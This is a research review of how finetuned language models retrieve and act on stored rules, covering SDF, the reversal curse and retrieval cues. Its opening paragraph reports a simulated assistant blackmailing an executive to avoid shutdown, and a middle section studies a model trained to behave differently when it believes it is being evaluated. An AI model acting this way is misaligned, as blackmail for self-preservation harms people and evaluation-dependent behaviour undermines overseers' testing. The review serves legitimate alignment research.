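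The same study tested rules of conduct in a simulated office, where a trained model played Alex, an email assistant who can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With no stated goal, the model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 runs. An instruction to put results before ethics raised this to 23, but stating the same goal between the tags as a fact about Alex raised it only to 14. The samples are small, but they suggest that C should use the same descriptive sentence as the training documents. Berglund and colleagues used instructions rather than descriptions in their in-context prompts, which may have widened the gap they found.

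### Side effects of training

Finetuning on thousands of documents about one subject does more than add a fact, and three of its side effects can distort the scores.

The subject may simply have become salient, so the model brings it up everywhere. One of Slocum and colleagues' false facts was about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model could mention the drug even when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that they had learned something true, so they were not detecting a falsehood.

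Training on documents about a subject can make a model mention it where it isn't relevant. To check for this, researchers can ask the trained and original models distantly related and unrelated questions and compare how often each mentions the subject. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in web text and by starting each document with a fixed marker that the model didn't have to predict, which tied the subject to the marker. For Pangolin, the equivalent control is to ask the weather question of a chatbot that the documents don't describe. If that chatbot also answers in German, the model has not learned a rule about Pangolin.

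Training can also change the output format. Sutradhar and Roger found that a model trained on documents alone drifted from its usual way of answering and began to mention the tags. They added ordinary questions with the original model's own answers to keep its style stable. A change of format can raise or lower a score. For example, accuracy halved when Turpin stopped accepting full sentences. To control for this, researchers can use the same prompt format for C and U, score the answers both strictly and leniently, and test a copy of the model finetuned on unrelated documents in the same style.

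Finally, the model may have *lost general ability*. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to measure how well Llama-3 8B separates simple truths from simple falsehoods. Before training, the average probability of truth the probe gave was 0.88 higher for the truths than for the falsehoods. After SDF on false facts, this gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. It stayed at 0.88 after training on travel-booking dialogues but fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, so falsehoods are not the only cause. Results for statements unrelated to the implanted fact, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, stayed mostly stable in the 8B model but shifted in a 3B one.

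Standard ability tests may miss this kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear change in MMLU, GPQA or GSM8K scores after SDF on single facts. But when they asked the models whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real, the average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For a rule, the most direct control is to measure C before and after finetuning, on the same items as U. If the finetuned model has become worse at answering in German when told to, its English replies as Pangolin are weaker evidence of whether it retrieved the rule.

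## Retrieval: what in the prompt brings a stored rule to bear

GPT-3 could recite Pangolin's rule and still answered the weather question in English. One explanation is that a stored description affects behavior only if something in the model's context calls it up. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, defend a general version of this claim. They argue that AI systems mostly apply what they have learned only when it is "explicitly or associatively cued by the current task". For a rule of conduct, the argument needs three premises:

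1. Training stores the rule under certain cues, chiefly the words that came before it in the documents.
2. The situation in which the rule applies may contain none of those cues.
3. Nothing else triggers the rule.

If all three are true, a model can recite a rule perfectly and never follow it, because the cue appears in the recall question but not in the situation where the rule applies. A model that reasons in writing may write the cue itself.

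### Stored under certain cues

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the best evidence for the first premise in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 made-up capital cities. One copy's training data gave the capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other's also gave them in four more forms, such as a question and the label "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

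When the prompt began the same statement, the copies completed it correctly 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. The researchers then wrote the request as a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form that neither copy had seen. The copy trained on statements answered correctly 0% of the time, and the other copy 97.7%. By every measure the researchers tried, the two had learned the new capitals equally well. When the researchers trained the first copy four times as long on the new capitals, its score stayed at 0%.

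Most of the effect came from the last few words of the request. In a run that mixed capitals with four other kinds of fact, ending the list item with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy was 2% when one closing word matched the training sentence and 97% when four did. Unrelated text before the request did not change which forms worked.

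Jang and colleagues could also trigger retrieval by changing the model's activations. When they copied the activations at the last position before the answer from a statement prompt into a list prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Activations from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so they can't have been supplying the answer. The capital was already stored in the weights, but the list prompt didn't trigger its retrieval.

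But a model can learn to respond to new cues. Earlier training on the label form helped with the new capitals, even when every capital in that training was wrong, and so did training on currencies. Large chat models have seen questions in many forms, which may be why they are less sensitive to wording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found no significant difference between questions that kept close to the source text and natural rewordings. The extreme sensitivity to closing words is probably limited to small models with narrow training. Sensitivity to the order in which a fact is stated is more persistent.

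### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" often don't learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on the fact that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person who learned that fact could. Some of the same researchers ran the Pangolin experiments.

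Researchers finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers then asked the model new questions in both directions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
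|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had to match a whole description exactly, which partly explains the 50% but not the zeros. When the model saw the description for a fact it had learned name first, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither more data nor showing other facts in both orders helped. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

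Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that A makes B more probable. That step doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so the link runs only from A to B.

Documents about a chatbot usually give its name before its rule, as in "Heron declines to give medical doses". A user who asks for a dose supplies the situation, which comes last in that sentence, and doesn't mention Heron. If the model learned the link only in the order it was written, the request may not retrieve the rule.

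The same study includes an experiment close to this case. The researchers finetuned Llama-1 models on instructions that paired 1,100 questions with answers, and included demonstrations for 1,000 of the pairs. One version of the instructions put the question first ("Answer *this question* with *this answer*"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*"). On the remaining 100 pairs, without demonstrations, models trained on the question-first version gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, while those trained on the answer-first version did so less than 7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to chance. Both versions had the same content, so a rule that names the behavior before the situation may be useless when the situation arises.

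The parallel with rules of conduct is not exact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid inverse. "Pangolin answers in German" implies that Pangolin is one chatbot that answers in German, but not that a reply in German comes from Pangolin. Going from a request for a dose to a rule about doses isn't strictly a reversal either. Still, the curse shows that a model may store a sentence in a form it can retrieve only from the opening words.

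### Reversal in recent models

The reversal curse still holds for facts that a model has read in only one order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested Gemma-3 4B and a model trained from scratch. Ordinary next-token training left both near 0% on reversed questions, although the training data showed many other facts in both orders. Training the models to restore hidden parts of a sentence raised the score, and a version of Gemma reached 45% on the invented celebrities. Accuracy went back to zero if the hidden part never included the name that the reversed question asked for. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the successful models had probably stored two separate entries.

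The cause seems to be word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches this conclusion through controlled experiments that separate the two explanations. When training covered both orders, the difference between forward and reversed questions nearly disappeared.

The gap between forward and reverse recall is much smaller for real facts. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models they tested showed a gap. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering cut its gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

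This improvement doesn't show that newer models learn differently, because the web states most well-known facts in both orders. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because many facts appear only a few times. A rule that a company has just invented for its own assistant is similarly rare, unless the company writes many documents about it.

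Calderon and colleagues also gave the reversed questions as multiple choice, and models did no worse on them than on the other questions. They take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it. But the options may instead have helped by supplying the missing cue. They include the name, so a model could start from each name and check whether the description follows, which is the order it learned.

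### A situation that shares some of the cues

According to the second premise, a situation may share no cues with the stored rule. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model can fail to apply the rule even when the situation shares an important cue with it.

They trained small models from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some documents named a codebook and listed its pairs. Others named one and used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, they left some pairs out of every message, so the models saw those pairs only in the lists. In the terms used for Pangolin, the models had a description of those pairs but no demonstration.

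The model could recite the list when given the codebook's name. It could also encode messages using the held-out pairs when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, its accuracy on such messages was close to zero, even though the prompt contained the codebook's name and the model had practiced the same task on thousands of other codebooks. The model recalled the list when the name followed a definition marker but not when it followed a message marker.

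This makes the claim about cues more plausible but also complicates it, because the standard weather prompt also contained Pangolin's name, and GPT-3 never replied in German there. A cue may have to appear in the right kind of text to work.

Lampinen and colleagues then placed the relevant training document in the context, among a few irrelevant ones, and the model's accuracy on the held-out pairs was high. They had trained this model with retrieved documents throughout. It also needed practice at using information from earlier in the same document; without that practice, its accuracy was only about 6%. Because the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, the experiment shows how much a model gains from having the right text in its context, but not how it would find that text on its own.

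### Other triggers

The third premise is the weakest, because associations can partly substitute for an explicit cue. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the model had to infer facts about invented categories. Suppose a model's training data includes the fact that many other birds have wings, but not that eagles do. "Eagle" and "bird" appear in similar contexts, and that may be enough for the model to produce "wings". The models did fairly well even on reversals when the data contained many such associations, but performance fell when the researchers removed most of them.

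They suggest that the same process may explain the German replies to prompts that gave only an alias of Pangolin. The model could associate "Latent AI" with Pangolin, and Pangolin with German, without having to make a logical inference.

If any association counts as a cue, the retrieval claim can't be tested, because any success can be explained by the presence of a cue and any failure by its absence. Researchers can make the claim testable by specifying the cues beforehand. Jang and colleagues did this for their sixteen forms of request by counting the closing words each one shared with the training sentence. Nobody has made a comparable count for rules of conduct.

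### Naming the model and stating the situation

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) varied the cues for a rule of conduct in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 machine-written documents about a fictional company, Guild AI. According to the documents, the company's X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.

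The researchers then trained the model further on examples in which answers to benchmark questions contained the mark and answers to ordinary users didn't. They measured how often it added the mark under different system prompts only after this training. In one prompt, they told the model that it belonged to the X100 series. In another, they added that it was "currently undergoing capability evaluation", and in a third they said instead that it was not being evaluated.

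| Test | No added prompt | X100 named | X100 named, evaluation stated | X100 named, evaluation denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.7% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks using tools) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
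| Agentic Misalignment (office scenarios) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The HarmBench results fit the retrieval claim well. The requests are part of an evaluation but contain no mention of it, and the model almost never marked its answers until the prompt mentioned evaluation. Naming only the family had little effect, even though the documents link the rule to that name.

However, the sentence about evaluation may remind the model of the rule, and it also states that the rule's condition is met. The figures would be the same if the model retrieved the rule every time but treated the harmful requests as genuine when that sentence was absent. Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mentioned the user's intent to test it in only 14% of a sample of HarmBench cases.

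The results on the other tests also limit what can be concluded from the HarmBench figures. On MMLU, the model added the mark 90.8% of the time with no added prompt. The exam format itself may be a cue, or the model may have learned from the training examples to mark anything that looks like an exam. On the two tests where it acted as an agent, the model rarely added the mark, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues note that these tests look very different from the training examples.

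The examples matter for every figure in the table because some of them came with the same system prompts later used in the test, including the one that announces an evaluation. The jump to 94.3% may therefore come from the examples as much as from the documents.

The document stage alone provides some evidence. After that stage, the model, when told that it was an X100, reasoned at length about whether the prompt was an evaluation and whether it should add the mark. The section sign appeared in 56% of its reasoning traces on eight of the tests, compared with about 1% for the original model on all sixteen. So the documents had given the model a rule that it often brought up without being asked about it. The researchers don't report the same count without the family's name in the prompt, so it's unclear whether the name called up the rule.

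An earlier model, built by Hua and colleagues, has a simpler trigger. According to Donnelly and colleagues, it writes type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of value each variable holds) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. It treats any interaction with a certain fictitious evaluation company as an evaluation. Researchers can therefore control the cue by inserting or removing the company's name, whereas the X100 model has to judge from a prompt's content whether the prompt is a test.

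### Behavior that changes without retrieval

One objection to the retrieval claim is that a model may not need to retrieve a rule's description to follow it. Training changes the model's weights, which can change its behavior without any retrieval, just as people who have learned to drive on the left don't consult the traffic code at each junction.

Such changes do occur when the training shows the behavior. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) put a rule about sets of three whole numbers in a model's prompt, recorded how the model judged new sets, and then trained it to make the same judgments without the rule. Over 100 games, one model scored 0.83 after this training and 0.84 with the rule in its prompt, and another scored 0.88 both ways. The training never required either model to store the rule as a sentence, so there may have been no sentence to retrieve.

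Saka's models learned from their own judgments, which are demonstrations. It is less clear whether documents can have the same effect. On Marks and colleagues' account, reading about a character could change how the model plays it, even if the model retains no particular sentence. Evans also says that some out-of-context reasoning may happen during training. One proposal is that finetuning shifts the network's activations by a constant amount in one direction, which would also not require retrieval.

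Behavior that depends on the prompt doesn't by itself show that a model is using a stored rule, because habits can depend on the prompt too. A model could learn to add a mark to exam questions, and to stop when told that nobody is evaluating it, without using a stored rule. Three other kinds of evidence would be more useful.

The first would come from changing a cue that is part of the description but irrelevant to the behavior. Whenever Donnelly and colleagues stated that an evaluation was under way, they also named X100. Adding a condition that states this without the name, and running all the conditions on the model that had read only the documents, would separate the two cues. If the mark appeared only when the prompt named X100, the name would probably be triggering the rule. If it appeared in every evaluation, the documents might have changed the model's general habits, or the model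 might have come to regard itself as an X100 without being told.

Researchers could also train the model until it no longer recited the rule, then check whether it still followed it. If the model stopped following the rule too, that would favor retrieval, provided that it could still follow the rule when it was in the prompt. If the model still followed the rule, the result would be harder to interpret. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that a model can hold two entries for what a person would call one fact, so the training might have erased the entry used for reciting and left another intact.

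The most direct test would adapt the swap that Jang and colleagues performed on capitals. Researchers would copy activations from a prompt in which the model successfully uses a chatbot's rule into the weather prompt for Pangolin. The source should be a different chatbot's rule, because activations from Pangolin's own might simply carry the idea of German. If activations from a prompt about Aardvark and its calling codes made Pangolin answer in German, the model must have stored Pangolin's rule but failed to retrieve it.

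## Rewording, document format and model size

Finetuning GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of a description barely raised its score, while finetuning it on 300 rewordings raised the score to 17%. A rewording adds no information about the rule, so it must help by changing how the network stores the rule. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in *Physics of Language Models*, using small models that they trained from scratch on text they had generated.

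### One biography or five

The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Each biography stated these facts in six sentences, and a program picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. After training a model on everyone's biographies, the researchers finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

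The model trained on one biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a fact begins, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
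| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

If the order of facts in Anya's biography never changes, her employer, Meta Platforms, always comes after her birth date, birth city, university and major. Hardly anyone else shares that combination, so the model can predict the employer from it without linking the employer to her name. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic". It works well on the training text but fails on a question, which contains her name and none of the other facts. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and then the model can predict it only from her name.

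The researchers tested this explanation with probes that read the models' activations at six points in a biography. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled rewordings, accuracy was already close to 100% at the earliest point, before the text had given any of the six facts. In another test, the researchers gave the models only a person's name. The better a probe could identify the facts from the resulting activations, the better the model answered questions after finetuning.

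A model can learn the wrong link even from varied text if two facts always appear together. In one version of the data, the birth date always came just before the birth city, while the order of the other facts varied. The probe then predicted the city much better once the date had appeared. Documents about a rule could have the same flaw. If every document about Pangolin mentioned its customers in Berlin before its German replies, a model might link German to the customers rather than to Pangolin.

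Rewording some facts can also help a model answer questions about facts that weren't reworded. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, and finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. The probes suggested that the model now stored the original people's facts at their names too. Adding general English text instead of celebrities didn't have this effect.

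Questions can partly replace rewording if the model gets them early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the initial training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It first learned the answers from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam using past papers.

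All of these tests measure recall. They explain how a name comes to retrieve a fact, but they don't test whether a model acts on that fact. This fits the Pangolin results, in which rewordings improved recall far more than use. The biography models were also tiny and had learned only biographies, although Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group later confirmed their results in Llama-7B, an ordinary pretrained model.

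### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning automates rewording and adds other kinds of variety. Slocum and colleagues build their training data in stages, with a language model doing most of the writing:

1. They start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the context can settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
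2. They reduce the context to key facts, short statements such as "professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F".
3. The model lists types of document that might mention a key fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. Within each type, it proposes ideas for specific documents.
5. It writes each document in full, then criticizes and revises it. One round of revision strengthens the trained model's belief in the fact, but a second does not.
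6. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and as many web pages, in a single pass.

A document is about 500 tokens long, so one claim takes about 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80. Smaller sets also work to some extent. The model typically began to favor the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most documents.

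Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out which qualities matter. They began with a poor set that contained vague statements, contradictions of the universe context and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent and direct improved the results considerably, while making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. Documents worked better than plain expository text with the same content, even when both had the same number of tokens.

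Repetition was less of a problem here than in the Pangolin experiments. With the amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of distinct documents didn't weaken belief in the more plausible facts. For one blatantly false fact, though, belief fell from 80% to 50% with 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. Even the smaller set contained 2,000 different texts, so these results don't contradict the finding that copies of one sentence are useless.

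In the researchers' experiment on document diversity, the least varied training set was 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context. Paraphrases alone were enough for the model to answer direct questions about the fact, but it needed documents with different subjects and purposes to use the fact more widely. Slocum and colleagues think diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact into what it already knows. The variety of cues may also matter, because an oven manual and a bakery's budget contain more words that a later task might share than paraphrases of a single description do.

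### Articles, questions and conversations

Developers can also present a fact as an answer to a question, but the results of two large sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether they should. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned far better from question-and-answer data than from articles. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models learned Anthropic's constitution better from documents than from the same content in chat form.

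Zhao and colleagues began with two common uses of finetuning. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on conversations in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model could match the resulting replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. They also trained it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, and it then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. The conversations demonstrate a tone whereas the articles describe events, but the tasks also differ in how much the model has to learn, because a tone is a single thing and the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers.

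To separate these influences, the researchers finetuned nearly 700 models on different combinations of format, number of facts and type of fact. They gave every format about the same amount of text per fact. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt. In-context accuracy was therefore close to perfect by design, so a low score can't mean that the task was too hard.

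Question-and-answer data gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning problems. It even beat article data when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, and the models usually produced a wrong number of the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Facts about a character the model was supposed to play were no easier to learn than facts about anyone else.

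Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about Claude's values into conversations. In each one, a user asks a suitable question and the assistant replies with a lightly rephrased version of the document. For every style of document they tried, models trained on the documents scored higher on tests of factual recall and hallucination than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behavior, the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

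The researchers think documents work better than conversations because a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining and learns from conversations how to use those facts. Training on conversations full of unfamiliar claims might then teach the model that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about this subject. The researchers say they don't fully understand the difference.

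Both studies include tests of recall, so they don't favor different formats simply because one measured recall and the other measured use. The difference lies more in the training text. In Zhao and colleagues' question-and-answer data, a typical answer is one sentence, such as a statement of how many authors a certain writer has cited as influences. In Kutasov and colleagues' chat data, the answer is a whole document, which resembles what Zhao and colleagues call an article. In the sample article they print, a user asks about a shrub and the assistant replies with a long passage containing more than a dozen figures. The less successful format in both studies therefore includes a long reply to a user's request.

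The biography experiments suggest why a short answer might work better than a long passage. In the passage, the model reads the shrub's altitude range, the rainfall and the temperature just before the number of valleys, 142, and it can use any of these as a cue for the number. In a short exchange, the number follows the shrub's name and a question about valleys, as it would when a user asks for it.

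The studies also differ in how much training data they used. Zhao and colleagues used between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and expect different trends with much larger amounts. Slocum and colleagues needed one to five million tokens of documents before the model began to adopt a false fact. Documents may work well only in large quantities, although Slocum and colleagues needed so many tokens partly because they were contradicting things the model already knew.

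In chat training, developers usually train the model to predict the assistant's words but not the user's. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations taught false facts less well than documents under this method, but equally well when the model also had to predict the user's words. If Kutasov and colleagues used the standard method, some of the advantage they attribute to documents could come from leaving out the user's words rather than from the format.

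With either format, a model could often state a fact but fail to use it in its reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could use a fact as one step in a longer argument, question-and-answer data lost their advantage. Training on examples of such reasoning worked best, but accuracy was still fairly low, and these examples were worse for teaching the model to answer direct questions.

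### The same text in a prompt

Text that works in training may not work the same way in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues pasted the universe context into the system prompt of a model that had not been finetuned. This was less effective on all their measures than a system prompt Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. Yet finetuning on paraphrases of the same context was enough to make a model answer direct questions as if the fact were true.

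Using both methods together didn't reliably help either. When the researchers also gave an SDF-trained model the persuasive prompt, its belief rose slightly for some kinds of fact and fell significantly for the most implausible ones. The researchers don't explain the fall. Perhaps the model examines an absurd claim when a prompt states it explicitly, but not when the claim has been trained into its weights.

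Sutradhar and Roger found a related difference when they trained Qwen3-8B to accept facts placed between tags in its prompt. On rough estimates and questions about a fact's consequences, this model used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained with SDF on that fact. On practical tasks, it was much more likely to cite the prompt as its source. It also did worse on every test for events dated after its original training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributed these facts to the prompt because it had no earlier knowledge of the events.

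A rule for a newly invented chatbot is like such an event, since the model has no earlier knowledge of it. This gives some reason to expect a model to treat the rule as somebody's instruction when it is in the prompt and as ordinary information when it comes from documents. This difference could matter more for a rule than for a fact, because only an instruction gives the model a reason to reply in German.

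### What a larger model improves

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, measured how much descriptions can change a model's behavior when its training examples suggest the opposite. They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refuses medical questions and answers questions about broken objects. They added statements that the assistant does give advice about certain body parts that were absent from the examples. They compared the first word of the model's reply, "Sure" or "Sorry", with that of a model trained on the examples alone.

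The measure is the change in log odds:

effect = ln(*p*₁ / *q*₁) − ln(*p*₀ / *q*₀)

Here *p* is the probability of the reply that the description calls for, and *q* is the probability of the opposite reply. The subscript 1 marks the model trained on the descriptions, and 0 marks the model that was not. The average effect was 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Under the formula, a probability of 1% would rise to about 1.8%, not to the 3% that Meinke and Evans give as a comparison. The effect was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

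The experiments on model size used another task, in which models write short profiles of teachers from a given country. In the examples, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions made the opposite claim about particular countries that the examples left out. The table gives the effect for models with 0.4 billion to 175 billion weights.

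| Test | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names its capital instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

If the examples alone gave a 20% chance of a female teacher, an effect of 0.52 would raise it to about 30%, while the descriptions implied roughly 90%. Making GPT-3 more than 400 times larger therefore had a modest effect, and the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model responded more strongly than both the largest GPT-3 and the larger Llama-2 model. Meinke and Evans conclude that there is no clear trend with size.

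The lower rows complicate this slightly. When the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female", the smallest GPT-3 model lost almost the whole effect, while the largest kept about two thirds of it. Larger models may depend less on shared words between the description and the required reply. But the two Llama-2 models show the opposite pattern in that row, though with only four training runs each. The gap between the GPT-3 models also nearly disappeared when the researchers added accurate descriptions of countries that did appear in the examples.

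Imran and colleagues found a sharper contrast between two newer models. GPT-4o benefited from reading descriptions of Axolotl and Pangolin, but GPT-4o mini did not. The researchers suggest that the number of weights explains the difference and that this kind of inference appears only above a certain level of ability. This explanation is a guess, because the study covered only two models and three chatbots.

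GPT-4o also showed the reverse pattern, getting better at following a rule while eventually getting worse at recalling its source. As the training on Axolotl's behavior continued, the model used more words that begin with vowels. The share of answers in which it called itself Axolotl rose at first, but by the sixth round it was lower than before that training began. Imran and colleagues note that the model may simply have been forgetting the descriptions.

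In other experiments, the wording and format of the training text mattered at every model size tested. Allen-Zhu and Li's larger model, with 682 million weights, still couldn't answer questions about people who had only one biography in the training text, even after reading it 1,350 times. Zhao and colleagues found the same differences between formats in Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The gap between stating a new fact and combining it with others also persists in models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

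SDF is somewhat more reliable in larger models. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs were as deep or deeper as model size increased. Yet a small recent model can do well with enough documents. Sutradhar and Roger's SDF models had 8 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as the largest GPT-3, but regularly used false facts in estimates several steps removed from those facts. The models had trained on 10,000 varied documents per fact and could reason in writing before answering.

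Size most clearly helps a model carry out a rule given in its prompt, as in the GPT-3 experiments. There is much less evidence that size makes a model more likely to act on a description it has only read in training, especially when its examples show something else.

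## Written reasoning as a bridge from stored rule to action

When a model answers the weather question as Pangolin without reasoning first, its knowledge of the rule has to influence the first word of the reply. If the model reasons first, it can write "I'm playing Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German". The rule is then in the context window, much as if the user had put it in the prompt.

Writing the rule down before acting replaces unprompted use of the stored rule with two tasks that models do much better. The model first recalls the rule by completing the sentence "Pangolin answers in", then uses it in context by replying in German. The written sentence can also supply a missing cue, such as the closing words that Jang and colleagues' small model needed to retrieve a capital.

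How much this helps depends on how often the model writes about the rule at all. Call that rate W. With R, C and U for recall, in-context use and unprompted use as before, and assuming that a wrongly recalled rule always leads to failure,

success = W × R × C + (1 − W) × U

With the earlier illustrative figures (R = 0.95, C = 0.80, U = 0.17), a model succeeds 17% of the time if it never writes about the rule, about 47% if it does so half the time (W = 0.5), and 76% if it always does.

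A low W may explain why asking GPT-3 to reason helped so little in the chatbot experiments. A base model told to think step by step may write about something else, such as the weather, instead of the cue. Writing the cue seems to have mattered when GPT-3 did it, since its score halved once Turpin stopped accepting replies that included the cue.

### Two new facts, with and without written steps

The effect of the written step is clearer in questions that require two stored facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on facts about invented people. In one training example, Russ is married to Hay, and in another, Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

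The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts and worded every question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with the steps written out. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the right answer. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability of a city taken from some other question.

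The order of the network's layers does not seem to explain the failure. The network has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so if it stores the marriage in a later layer than the birthplace, the second lookup comes too late. But if the network spread its facts evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only Llama's earlier layers on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces, and the model still failed. A version that they trained to represent "Hay" partway through the network whenever the question mentioned Russ's spouse also failed.

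They suspect the model has trouble because it needs to use "Hay" in two ways. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output from the sentence about the marriage, but it needs "Hay" as an input to look up the birthplace. The internal pattern that leads to writing a name may not work for looking something up. If the model writes the name, it reads it back as an ordinary input. This hypothesis would explain why writing a single word can make such a difference.

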